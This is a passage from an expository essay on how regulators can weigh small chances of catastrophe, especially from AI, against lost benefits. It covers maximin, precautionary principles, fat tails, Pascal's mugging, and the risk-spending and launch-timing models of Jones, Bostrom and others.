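Under maximin and minimax regret, the choice doesn't depend on *p*. Maximin would lead to a ban even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion. The threshold rule, by contrast, is too sensitive to the cutoff. With a cutoff of 1.5%, officials would count the utopia and ignore the catastrophe. The result can also depend on how they group the dangers. A 6% chance of disaster exceeds a 5% threshold, but an agency that divided it into three kinds of disaster, each with a 2% chance, would ignore all three.

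Another common suggestion is to treat all possible futures as equally likely when nobody knows the odds. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls this essentially arbitrary. In the example, with three equally likely futures, the safeguards are worth about 36 on average, which is better than the ban. If someone lists two kinds of catastrophe instead of one, with the same payoffs, the safeguards' average falls to about −173 and the ban becomes the better choice, even though nothing about the technology has changed.

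### When maximin makes sense

In *Maximin*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2019) calls maximin "a terrible idea" for regulation in general because it is likely to reduce well-being, but he describes four conditions in which it is attractive. In two of them, the worst outcome is either so likely or so bad that expected value may also favour preventing it, so maximin adds little. The third is a distribution in which very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones. The fourth, and most distinctive, is deep uncertainty.

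The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin suited a chooser who has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gaining more than maximin guarantees, and could suffer an unacceptable outcome under the alternatives. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these conditions and illustrated it with two options. One will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and the other will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, the extra $50 is not worth the risk of being shot. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, so applying the principle still requires a rough judgment of probability.

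Real technologies seldom meet Rawls's condition about gains. Sunstein points out that eliminating the worst cases for AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. In the invented example, the ban gives up a possible utopia, so Rawls's reasoning doesn't support it even if nobody knows the odds.

Sunstein therefore proposes that officials roughly compare how much worse one policy's worst case is than another's with what they would lose by avoiding it. They can often do this without probabilities. Suppose that allowing a technology could bring either $2 billion a year in net benefits or a net loss of $10 million. Maximin requires a ban, but a country could easily absorb the loss, so it would be more sensible to allow the technology for its potential benefits. Sometimes officials can decide by knowing the range of possible outcomes, even if they don't know the odds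 within it. A rule that costs $100 million and brings between $150 million and $5 billion in benefits is worth adopting because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost.

Maximin also works badly when a country faces many dangers at once. Sunstein imagines a society with a list of possible catastrophes of unknown probability and another list of serious but lesser harms, some of them 90% likely. If it spends whatever is needed to eliminate the catastrophes, it may have nothing left to address the harms that are very likely to happen.

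A compromise is to maximise expected value among the policies whose worst outcome stays above some floor. Sunstein cites experiments in which most people chose a similar rule for dividing goods, maximising the average as long as nobody fell below a decent floor. In the invented example, a floor of −1,000 excludes free development and makes the safeguards the best policy, while a floor of −500 leaves only the ban. The compromise is easier to defend than pure maximin, but someone has to decide how large a loss society should refuse to risk.

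Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, argues that it makes sense to take precautions against worst-case scenarios whenever catastrophe is possible. This is partly because of deep uncertainty, but also because people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses, and politicians may delay precautions when the costs are immediate and the benefits are decades away. Someone who rejects maximin could still accept the principle as a correction for these two failings.

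Tokson applies maximin to AI, arguing that the rule can maximise welfare when a technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe. But anyone who accepts the 10% survey figure Tokson relies on can use expected value instead. With the invented payoffs, a 10% risk justifies a ban under either rule. Tokson also doesn't follow maximin to its usual conclusion, and praises a Californian bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers, which is much closer to the safeguards than to the ban.

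### Why precaution against every risk forbids every step

Maximin at least compares the worst case with regulation to the worst case without it. The strong precautionary principle, as Sunstein (2002) reads it in *The Paralyzing Principle*, instead calls for regulation against any plausible risk to health, safety or the environment. He objects that restrictions also create such risks, so the principle forbids the very restrictions it requires.

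One of Sunstein's cases is arsenic in American drinking water. Under the existing limit of 50 parts per billion, more than 100 people a year might die in the worst case, which seems to justify a stricter limit. But the Environmental Protection Agency feared that the cost of a stricter limit would lead some people to switch from their local water systems to private wells, which are highly contaminated. A regulator who must prevent every plausible risk can neither keep the limit nor tighten it. Likewise, US Navy exercises may harm whales and other marine mammals, but suspending them may leave the country less prepared for war.

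*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) concludes that the strong version of the principle "leads in no directions at all", because it forbids everything. Sunstein argues that many people still find the principle helpful because they usually have only one of the risks in view. People feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and often assume that nature is benign and that danger comes from human intervention. They also worry most about dangers that come easily to mind, so air travel frightens many people while heat waves get little attention.

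This defeats a principle that applies to every risk, but it is less damaging to one that applies only to catastrophes, since many restrictions carry no catastrophic risk. When both the technology and the restriction carry one, officials can still compare the two. Suppose that, after a ban, a rival country might develop the technology carelessly, so that the ban's payoff in the catastrophic future is −900 instead of 0. Maximin then favours the safeguards, whose worst outcome is −800. Officials will reach that answer only if they look for the dangers of a ban as carefully as for those of the technology.

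### Whether officials can avoid using probabilities

Phillips-Robins argues that cost-benefit analysis is possible even under deep uncertainty. People who say that nobody can put a probability on a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow still take the subway, so they must think an attack very unlikely. The economist Milton Friedman argued on similar grounds that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event.

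A more formal version is the *Dutch book argument*. If the odds a person accepts on different bets break the laws of probability, someone else can offer them a set of bets that is certain to lose them money. A common reply is that a sensible person would refuse to bet on strange events. Phillips-Robins answers that governments can't refuse, because doing nothing is also a policy, and society will suffer if that policy is wrong.

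Phillips-Robins therefore concludes that US agencies should estimate probabilities even for extinction risks, and proposes adding such risks to Circular A-4, the White House guidance on how agencies assess regulations. Agencies would also report on catastrophic risks each year, with experts' probability estimates, and would not dismiss a risk merely because it fell below an arbitrary threshold.

Phillips-Robins also argues that maximin is useless for everyday policy. No available measure can rule out a pandemic, so every policy has the same worst case and maximin ranks them all equally. The invented example avoids this problem only because it assumes that a ban always works. If people could evade the ban and the safeguards could fail completely, all three policies would have a worst outcome of −2,000. This objection is more serious than the usual complaint that maximin is too cautious, because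 most precautions make a catastrophe less likely rather than less severe, and a rule without probabilities doesn't count that as a benefit.

The argument against deep uncertainty is weaker. An official who chooses the safeguards in the example has acted as if the chance of catastrophe were between 0.25% and 3.3%, but the choice doesn't reveal a more precise figure, and the official may not have one in mind. Consistent bets also don't have to be based on accurate probabilities, since a person who puts the risk at 0.001% and a person who puts it at 40% can both avoid a Dutch book.

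Sunstein replies to Friedman that an observer could infer probabilities from how Sunstein's two Labradors react to cars and strangers, but the dogs may still sometimes face real uncertainty. Sunstein also quotes the philosopher Jon Elster, who held that even if we can always elicit a probability from someone, it may not be rational to act on it.

Phillips-Robins also gives the example of a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of causing widespread harm that the trials missed. Maximin would require the regulator to reject the drug. But this example includes a probability, and Sunstein defends maximin mainly for cases without one. For the same reason, he rejects the economists' charge that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion.

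The two positions overlap in practice. Sunstein accepts that complete uncertainty is rare and that regulators can often give a range, such as 1% to 5%. Phillips-Robins accepts that when the numbers are very uncertain, an agency needs a plausible case in words as well as a calculation. Officials can therefore start with a range and check whether their choice changes within it. In the invented example, the safeguards are best throughout a range of 1% to 3%, but a ban is better at some probabilities in a range of 1% to 5%. With the wider range, officials would need more evidence or a judgment about how much risk to accept.

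### Weitzman's dismal theorem and Nordhaus's reply

Expected value can also fail when people do have probabilities. Very tall people are so rare that a calculation about human height can safely ignore the extremes. In a *fat-tailed* distribution, cases become rarer much more slowly as they get more extreme. Phillips-Robins gives the US stock market as an example. If its monthly changes had followed a bell curve, as height does, the largest fall in 150 years would have been about 15%, but it was actually 26%.

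*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) showed how such tails can overwhelm a cost-benefit analysis. Analysts have to infer how widely outcomes vary from limited observations, which provide little information about the extremes. Even if the true distribution is a bell curve, uncertainty about its width gives their forecast a fat tail. Economists also normally assume that each further loss of consumption hurts more than the last. As the imagined disaster gets worse, the value of a little extra consumption rises faster than the disaster's probability falls. Averaged over all possible disasters, that value is infinite. Taken literally, this result, known as the *dismal theorem*, means that people today should give up almost everything they have to make the future slightly safer.

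The economist William Nordhaus first replied in 2009, in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, illustrates these conditions with a simpler model. Let *c* be the consumption left after a disaster. When *c* is near zero, its probability density is proportional to *c* to the power *k*, so a lower *k* means a fatter tail. The harm is proportional to 1 divided by *c* to the power α − 1, where α measures aversion to risk. Expected harm is finite only if α is less than *k* + 2.

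If *k* is 1 and α is 3.5, each halving of the remaining consumption cuts the probability of a disaster of about that size by a factor of 4 but increases the harm by a factor of about 5.7. Deeper disasters therefore add more and more to the total, which grows without limit. If *k* is 1.5 and α is 2.5, the probability falls by a factor of about 5.7 while the harm grows by a factor of only 2.8, so the total is finite. A fat tail therefore produces the theorem's result only if it is very fat or people are very averse to risk.

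Nordhaus also objects to the assumption that harm becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero. A society that believed this would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10 to the power of a million. No real society would do so, which suggests that people regard extinction as extremely but not infinitely bad.

The evidence Nordhaus collected on past disasters is less decisive. In data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, output per person fell by more than half in about 1.1% of the ten-year periods, and the tail was not fat enough for the theorem to apply. But the rest of the world could still trade with these countries and send them aid, which would not be true in a worldwide disaster. The tail also appeared fatter when Nordhaus looked only at declines of more than 70%, though that estimate was much less certain.

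Putting a limit on the possible harm removes the infinity, but Weitzman had argued from the start that this doesn't solve the problem, because the answer then depends on where the analyst puts the limit. Weitzman set a minimum level of consumption by analogy with what people pay to reduce their own risk of death. Depending on the value chosen, the minimum was 1% or 0.1% of present consumption, and no existing climate model examined losses that large. Replying to Nordhaus's first critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) added that conventional analyses are fragile too. Economists fit a curve to the estimated damage from small amounts of warming and extend it to large amounts, but many curves fit equally well and give enormously different results when extended. Dethier observes that Nordhaus and Weitzman disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities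 should affect political decisions.

Nordhaus offers a practical way to test whether extreme events affect a decision. Suppose a town is deciding how close to a fault people may build. It plans for earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of happening each year, and concludes that buildings should be 100 metres away. It then repeats the analysis with cutoffs of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the distance stays close to 100 metres, the town can ignore the rarer earthquakes. If it rises to 200, then 400, then 1,000, the decision depends on the rare events and any cutoff is arbitrary. Trying several cutoffs is better than fixing one in advance, because officials can see how much the cutoff affects their answer.

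Nordhaus also points out that the original theorem contains no policies. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, their harm would be the same whatever a government did, so it would not affect the government's choice.

### Pascal's mugging and the price of escaping it

A single far-fetched possibility can also dominate an expected-value calculation. Some scientists once suggested that a particle accelerator might create a "strangelet", a particle that could collapse the Earth into an extremely dense sphere. The judge Richard Posner, cited by Phillips-Robins, put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion or more. At $600 trillion, avoiding a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would be worth $600,000, which is too little to justify banning accelerators. But counting the lives of all future generations could raise the figure so much that the same chance would outweigh every benefit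 of physics.

If large enough stakes can outweigh any improbability, people can block a project merely by suggesting that it might end the world. This problem is known as *Pascal's mugging*. *Fanaticism* is the willingness to let tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes determine decisions.

Fanaticism is hard to reject without accepting something else that seems wrong. Phillips-Robins starts with a policy that is certain to save one life. A policy with a 99.999% chance of saving a million lives is clearly better. Multiplying the chance by 99.999% again also seems better if the number of lives saved grows enough. But after about 1.15 million such steps, each of which seemed like an improvement, the chance of saving anyone is only one in 100,000.

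Beckstead and Thomas prove in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. A *reckless* theory recommends giving up any certain benefit for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough gain. A *timid* theory permits passing up an arbitrarily large potential gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk. A *non-transitive* theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

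Everyday cases make both recklessness and timidity look foolish. In *Summary*, a short account of the paper, Francis gives the example of borrowing £20,000 from a loan shark for a party because your lottery ticket might win tomorrow. It would be just as unreasonable to run out of toilet paper because a car might kill you on the way to the shops. Non-transitive preferences are no better, since a person who has them may pay for a series of exchanges and end up with the option they started with.

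Most proposed ways to avoid fanaticism have one of these problems. One proposal sets an upper and a lower limit on how much any outcome can matter. Near the upper limit, even a vast improvement counts for almost nothing, so people become extremely timid. Near the lower limit, further harm also counts for almost nothing, so they may gamble wildly to avoid a disaster. Ignoring probabilities below some threshold is also timid, because a minuscule drop in probability can make the chance of an enormous benefit worthless.

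Phillips-Robins prefers to be more sceptical of larger claims. An analyst's claim that an environmental clean-up will save ten lives is plausible, but if the figure is billions, the analyst has probably made a mistake. In some statistical models, the probability that a claim is true falls so quickly as the claimed benefit rises that larger promises have a lower expected value. This is a good defence against Pascal's mugging, in which someone promises a huge benefit without evidence, but it doesn't help when the tiny probability is well supported. It could also lead officials to dismiss a sound warning because the danger is so large.

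*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a blog post responding to Beckstead and Thomas, proposes abandoning formal decision theory where it leads to paradox, since people managed without it for most of history. That is reasonable advice for individuals, but regulators have to explain their decisions to people who disagree, so they need to be able to explain when to stop trusting the calculation.

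These puzzles don't justify dismissing all concern about unlikely catastrophes, although some people use them that way. A 1% risk is not a Pascal's mugging, and people routinely buy insurance and wear seatbelts against less likely dangers. The invented example involves neither tiny probabilities nor unlimited stakes. An official should be suspicious of a policy that is worthwhile only because of a one-in-a-trillion chance that nobody can support with evidence.

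### Whether a utopian tail cancels a catastrophic one

If officials take small chances of disaster seriously, they should do the same for small chances of immense good. Sunstein calls these "miracles" and suggests they may be the mirror image of worst cases. Officials may then be tempted to assume the two extremes cancel out and plan only for the ordinary future.

In the invented example, the extremes cancel under free development. The utopia contributes 0.02 × 1,000, or 20, to the expected value, and the catastrophe contributes −20. With safeguards, the utopia contributes 18 and the catastrophe −8, for a net of 10. An official who assumed from the start that the extremes cancel would compare only the ordinary payoffs, 10 for free development and 9 with safeguards. They would choose free development and lose almost half of the expected value available. Extremes that cancel under one policy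 may not cancel under another, so officials need to ask how much each policy changes each extreme.

Treating extreme good and bad outcomes as cancelling out is more reasonable when nobody has evidence about either and no available policy affects one more than the other. If someone claims without evidence that an accelerator might destroy the Earth, it is fair to answer that its discoveries might save humanity instead. Once there is evidence for either claim, or a cheap way to prevent the disaster, the two possibilities no longer cancel out.

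An extreme gain and an extreme loss may also differ in value even when they involve the same amount of money or number of people. Extra income usually matters less to richer people, so an even chance of doubling everyone's income or losing all of it is a bad bet. The example's payoffs already account for this because they measure value directly.

Timing also matters, because a society that postpones a utopia may still reach it but cannot recover from extinction. This is a reason to give more weight to the catastrophe, but only if the delay is temporary and people learn something from it. Suppose a brief pause would do no harm and would reveal which future was coming, and the government would then use the safeguards in the two good futures and a ban in the bad one. The expected value would be 0.97 × 9 + 0.02 × 900, or 26.73, compared with 18.73 for adopting the safeguards immediately. A pause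 that revealed nothing would add no value, and a permanent one would be worth no more than the ban.

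## Weighing a small chance of catastrophe against lost benefits

To apply expected value to a technology, officials need to measure the deaths a precaution might prevent and the benefits it might delay on a common scale. Economists usually use money, though some recent arguments use years of life.

### What a precaution is worth

The value of a precaution is how much it reduces the probability of a catastrophe, times the number of deaths the catastrophe would cause, times the *value of a statistical life*. The value of a statistical life is the total a group of people would pay to prevent one expected death among them. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, that value is $10 million.

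Suppose a programme cuts the chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the United States by 0.1 percentage points. The population is about 340 million, so the programme prevents 340,000 deaths in expectation. If preventing one death is worth $12 million, the programme is worth about $4.1 trillion, or $12,000 per person.

The $12 million is a little above the usual round number. Gilson (2026), who interviewed the economist Charles Jones for Stanford's business school, reports that the federal government generally uses $10 million when it sets health, safety and environmental rules. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, describes the official figures as around $10 million or more. The choice between the two matters much less than the other assumptions:

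| Assumption (each row keeps the changes above it) | Value of the programme |
|---|---|
| $12 million per life | $4.1 trillion |
| $10 million per life | $3.4 trillion |
| The catastrophe would come in ten years, and officials discount the future at 3% a year | $2.5 trillion |
| The programme has only a one-in-four chance of working | $630 billion |
| The catastrophe would kill a tenth of the population, not everyone | $63 billion |

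The last figure would still justify spending $50 billion, but not $500 billion. A programme also can't remove more risk than there is. The median expert in the LEAP survey put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow, and in that case no programme could cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points.

Officials can put a dollar value on the lost benefits in the same way. If the programme delayed medical treatments by a year, and those treatments would have saved 50,000 Americans in that year, the delay would cost $500 billion. The programme would barely be worthwhile if its benefits were worth $630 billion, and would do far more harm than good if they were worth $63 billion.

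### How much to spend on behalf of people alive today

Shulman and Thornley argue for this kind of calculation in their book chapter *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes? Longtermism's Limited Role*. Longtermism is the view that the interests of people in the distant future should be a major moral priority, and its supporters often defend spending on extinction risks by pointing to the trillions of people who might one day live. According to Jones's summary of the chapter, this argument isn't essential, because a standard cost-benefit analysis can justify large spending even if it gives future generations no weight.

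Counting only the benefits to present citizens is politically useful, since a government can act without first persuading voters to care about people born thousands of years from now. But a government that reasons this way should stop spending once the next dollar brings its citizens less than a dollar of benefit, even if future people or foreigners would gain from further spending. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so an American calculation of this kind leaves out most of the people at risk.

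Jones applies the same reasoning to AI. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up roughly 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. Jones admits there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount, but the response suggests that people will pay a lot to avoid such dangers. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over 10 to 20 years, that is about 5–10% of income a year.

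Jones built a model to estimate how much a government should spend on safety. In it, people pay for safety for ten years and then either survive or all die. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The average best amount was 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. In the other third it was zero, either because the risk was very small or because spending did little to reduce it.

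These percentages look too high on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, but removing a third of a percentage point of risk is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The percentages are apparently too high because the model measures income in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years of consumption. With the same units for both, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP for a 10% risk and zero for a 1% risk.

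This undermines the claim, which Jones repeated in the interview with Gilson, that a 1% risk is enough to justify spending more than $310 billion a year. But Jones also cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, the corrected model still supports spending about 8% of GDP a year. The model assumes how effective safety spending is, and Jones did not measure it. Some measures may be far more effective than the baseline assumes, and these could be worth paying for even if the risk is 1%.

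Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach an even larger figure. They find that a planner acting for society would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid the danger from AI, even at the 1% risk they associate with the AI researcher Yann LeCun. But they assume this sacrifice buys complete safety along with enormous economic growth. Their figure is therefore the most a society should pay for a perfect solution, and a real programme that might fail would be worth less.

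### How much risk faster growth can justify

Jones (2025) assumes that people will develop AI and asks how much they should spend on safety. In an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones asks when they should continue and when they should stop. In the simplest case, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone, and Jones asks how large a risk would be worth taking.

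The acceptable risk depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a coefficient of risk aversion. If the coefficient is 1, known as log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Jones finds that people with this utility might accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for the growth. If the coefficient is 2 or more, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being cannot rise above a fixed ceiling. The acceptable risk then falls to about 2% or less.

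A simplified example shows why. In Jones's figures, the remaining life of an average American is worth about 180 years of consumption. If that person has 40 years left, each year of life is worth about 4.5 years of consumption. Suppose that AI would immediately and permanently multiply everyone's consumption, which would otherwise stay the same. The largest risk of extinction worth accepting would be:

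| Coefficient of risk aversion | For 10 times the consumption | For 100 times the consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 34% | 51% |
| 2 | 17% | 18% |
| 3 | 10% | 10% |

The larger gain justifies a much larger risk if the coefficient is 1, but it makes almost no difference if the coefficient is 2 or 3, because tenfold consumption already brings people close to the ceiling on utility. If ordinary growth would make them richer anyway, they have even less to gain from AI, so the acceptable risk is lower still.

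Jones's answer changes again if AI also prevents deaths. Even with a coefficient of 3, people would accept a risk of about 25% if AI halved their death rate. Someone who already lives comfortably gains little from more money but a great deal from more years of life. They also care about their total chance of dying, whether from cancer or AI. An official who expects AI mainly to make people richer should therefore be much more cautious than one who expects it to cure most diseases.

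### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom builds on this point about longer lives by asking when people should launch an AI far more capable than humans. He compares the dilemma to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects Baum's comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could prevent all of those deaths, a 47-day delay would lose as many lives as a 0.1-percentage-point cut in the risk of human extinction would save.

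The paper takes a *person-affecting* stance, meaning it counts only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom leaves the *impersonal* stance, which also counts everyone who might live later, for future work.

In the simplest model, the only choice is to launch now or never. People alive today have an average of 40 years left. After a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, the average person can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years with a launch and 40 years without one. Launching gives the longer life expectancy whenever *x* is below about 97%.

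This result doesn't show whether launching later would be better. Bostrom's next model lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk by a constant percentage each year. During the wait, about one person in 40 dies each year and misses the chance of a much longer life. If *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, *m*₁ the rate afterwards and *r* the continuous rate at which the risk falls, the best time to launch is when the risk has dropped to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*). That threshold is about 19% if the risk falls by 10% a year and about 3% if it falls by 50% a year.

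The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give these waiting times:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
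| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are longest when the initial risk is high and safety research makes slow but useful progress. If the research makes almost no progress, waiting achieves little, and if it progresses very fast, people don't need to wait long.

Bostrom then adds more realistic assumptions. Discounting future years by 3% a year reduces the value of a very long life, so it usually favours waiting. Assuming that life after the launch would be twice as good favours launching sooner. A mild aversion to gambling with one's remaining years favours waiting again. Bostrom concludes that these changes don't overturn the basic result, but that is true only when safety improves quickly. With an initial risk of 50% that halves each year, the best wait stays between 3.2 and 3.9 years as each assumption is added. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the best policy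 changes from an immediate launch to a 29-year wait, back to an immediate launch, and then to a 4.4-year wait.

In a later model, Bostrom varies the rate of safety progress. Before superintelligence is technically possible, researchers have to study weaker systems. Once they have the real system, they can test it directly and use it to help with their work, so Bostrom assumes that the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next year. Progress then slows because the easier problems have been solved. In one scenario, where the system will be ready in five years and the initial risk is 20%, the best policy is to pause for about nine months once it is ready. If people could also speed up development, the best policy would be to build the system as soon as possible and then pause for 1.3 years.

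Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It depends on the burst of safety progress once the system exists, which is plausible but which no one has observed. It also requires developers who have raced to build the system to be able to stop. Bostrom thinks a leading developer using up its lead to take precautions would cause fewer problems than a government ban, but notes that any such lead is currently only a few months.

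The best launch time also differs from person to person. Old, ill or poor people have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should usually prefer an earlier launch than young and comfortable people. Bostrom therefore argues that giving priority to the worst off would shorten the wait. He also lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as by moving development to less careful countries or becoming permanent, but he says the models do not support any specific policy on their own.

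### Why counting future people favours safety

By contrast, Bostrom concluded in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* that, from the impersonal stance, even very long delays to technology can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction.

Suppose that humanity could flourish for a billion years if it survives the next century. Delaying a technology by one year would lose about a billionth of that future, while cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth of it. That reduction would be worth a delay of up to 10 million years. The deaths during the delay still count, but they are very few compared with the number of people who might live later.

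The impersonal stance gives no reason for a pause that leaves the risk of extinction unchanged, and little reason for one that never ends. But if waiting reduces that risk even slightly, people who take this stance have a strong reason to wait, whereas people who count only the living may not.

### Objections to Bostrom's 2026 paper

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects first that Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations and gives no weight to his concern for them. He also objects that it measures how well people's lives go rather than what they want. If asked what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, most people would probably find the question absurd, and would not answer 95%, 20% or even 1%.

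Häggström highlights the cases in which an immediate launch is calculated to be the best choice despite a 95% risk. In Bostrom's basic timing model, this happens only if safety research makes no progress. When Bostrom discounts future years by 3%, the best choice in that case is never to launch, even if life after the launch would be twice as good. But launching immediately at a 50% risk remains the best choice under several sets of assumptions, and many people would find that almost as alarming.

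Häggström's other main objection is that Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. Häggström thinks nobody should take the most momentous action in history without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Critics on the forum LessWrong similarly objected to the surgery comparison, because a patient normally decides whether to have an operation, whereas here someone else would decide for everyone, including people who would refuse. Bostrom's models can be used to estimate whether a gamble would lengthen the average life, but not to determine who has the right to take it.

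In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic argued that the choice of moral stance determines the answer, because almost any gamble on AI will look worthwhile if only people alive today matter and only AI can make them nearly immortal. Another noted that killing 97% of people so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years would be justified under the same formula, since the average would be 42 years per person, more than the 40 they would otherwise have left. Others asked why the paper gave so little attention to safer ways of extending life, and whether AI might leave people in conditions worse than death.

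Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered. He said it might deserve some influence, and that philosophers often work out what a single view implies before combining it with others, as he had done for the impersonal stance in earlier papers. He added that governments behave more as if they served their present citizens than as if they served all possible future people equally. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would make it reasonable to wait longer.

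The critics answered that people can care less about future generations than about themselves and still care very much whether humanity survives. Governments, for example, plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years. If everyone became infertile but still lived a happy, healthy life of normal length, most politicians would call it a catastrophe. A defender of the paper cited falling birth rates and rising fossil fuel emissions as evidence that concern for the distant future is weak. This evidence suggests that people's concern is limited, but the person-affecting models give no weight to it.

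Bostrom's paper does discuss people's concern for others. Wanting one's children to live long lives favours delay, while wanting one's parents to live longer favours speed, and Bostrom thinks these may roughly cancel out. That may be right for living relatives, but it doesn't answer Häggström's worry about people not yet born.

Häggström and some forum critics also accuse Bostrom of a *motte-and-bailey* tactic, making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. Bostrom states the paper's limits clearly in its title and near the beginning, but he also says without qualification that surgery is the appropriate comparison for superintelligence, which readers could easily take as general advice. Officials who cite the 97% figure should also state its assumptions.

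### What separates the results

These models give different results because they differ in three assumptions, and one case from Bostrom's timing model shows how much each assumption matters. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is eight months.

The length of the wait depends partly on whose interests count. A forum commenter suggested a variant in which people living today would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the 20% case, this lengthens the wait from eight months to almost 11 years and lowers the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%. Even a modest concern for future people therefore changes the policy, and the argument doesn't rely on a future lasting billions of years.

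The results also depend on *how large the benefit is*. If AI would add only 20 years to the average life instead of 1,360, the highest acceptable risk in the launch-now-or-never model falls from 97% to 33%. In the 20% case, the best wait is again almost 11 years, even if only people alive today count. In Jones's results, too, people who expect only more wealth should accept much less risk than people who expect much longer lives.

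The third is *whether delay makes the technology safer*. For people alive today, launching immediately is best if the 20% risk falls by only 1% a year, but waiting 2.6 years is best if it falls by 50% a year. Technical errors can also change results about pauses. Houlden (2024), in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, corrected the calculations in August 2025, and the new version found cases in which some pause was best. Some economists argue that faster progress can itself reduce the danger. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) gives the reason that a richer and more advanced society may be able to protect itself sooner.

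*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) calculates how productive safety research would have to be for a delay to work. In the scenario, which uses judgments from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, an AI company working at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to surpassing top experts at nearly all mental work. The chance of catastrophe along the way is 75%. A regulator wants to keep the monthly risk to about 1% without delaying the company by more than a year, in case a rival catches up. To meet both limits, safety research must halve the danger almost six times by the end. At the assumed productivity, this would take about 17 months if the company used all its computing power for safety.

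The company has 30 months, so if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can meet both the risk limit and the deadline. If productivity is about a fifth above that minimum, the company can meet both by doing only safety research at first, then developing the technology while continuing the safety work. The chance of catastrophe then falls to 8%, and customers lose about 13% of the value of the company's services over five years. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. A government that imposes a delay for safety should therefore make sure that safety research is done during the delay, and look for evidence that the danger is falling.

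## What precaution and delay have cost in practice

A government responding to a suspected danger can mistakenly restrict something safe (a *false positive*, or *false alarm*) or permit something harmful (a *false negative*). In a 1978 argument summarised in a National Academies publication, the economist Talbot Page held that weighing these mistakes requires knowing the cost and probability of each. If permitting a harmful product would cost 99 times as much as restricting a safe one, an effective restriction has the lower expected cost whenever the chance that the product is harmful is above 1%.

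Studies of past decisions mostly provide evidence about the costs of precaution and delay. They provide much less evidence about the probabilities of different outcomes, because researchers usually choose their cases after they know how things turned out.

### A century of warnings about asbestos

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013, is the best-known collection of cases in which governments acted too late. *Asbestos*, by Gee and Greenberg, describes one of the longest of these cases.

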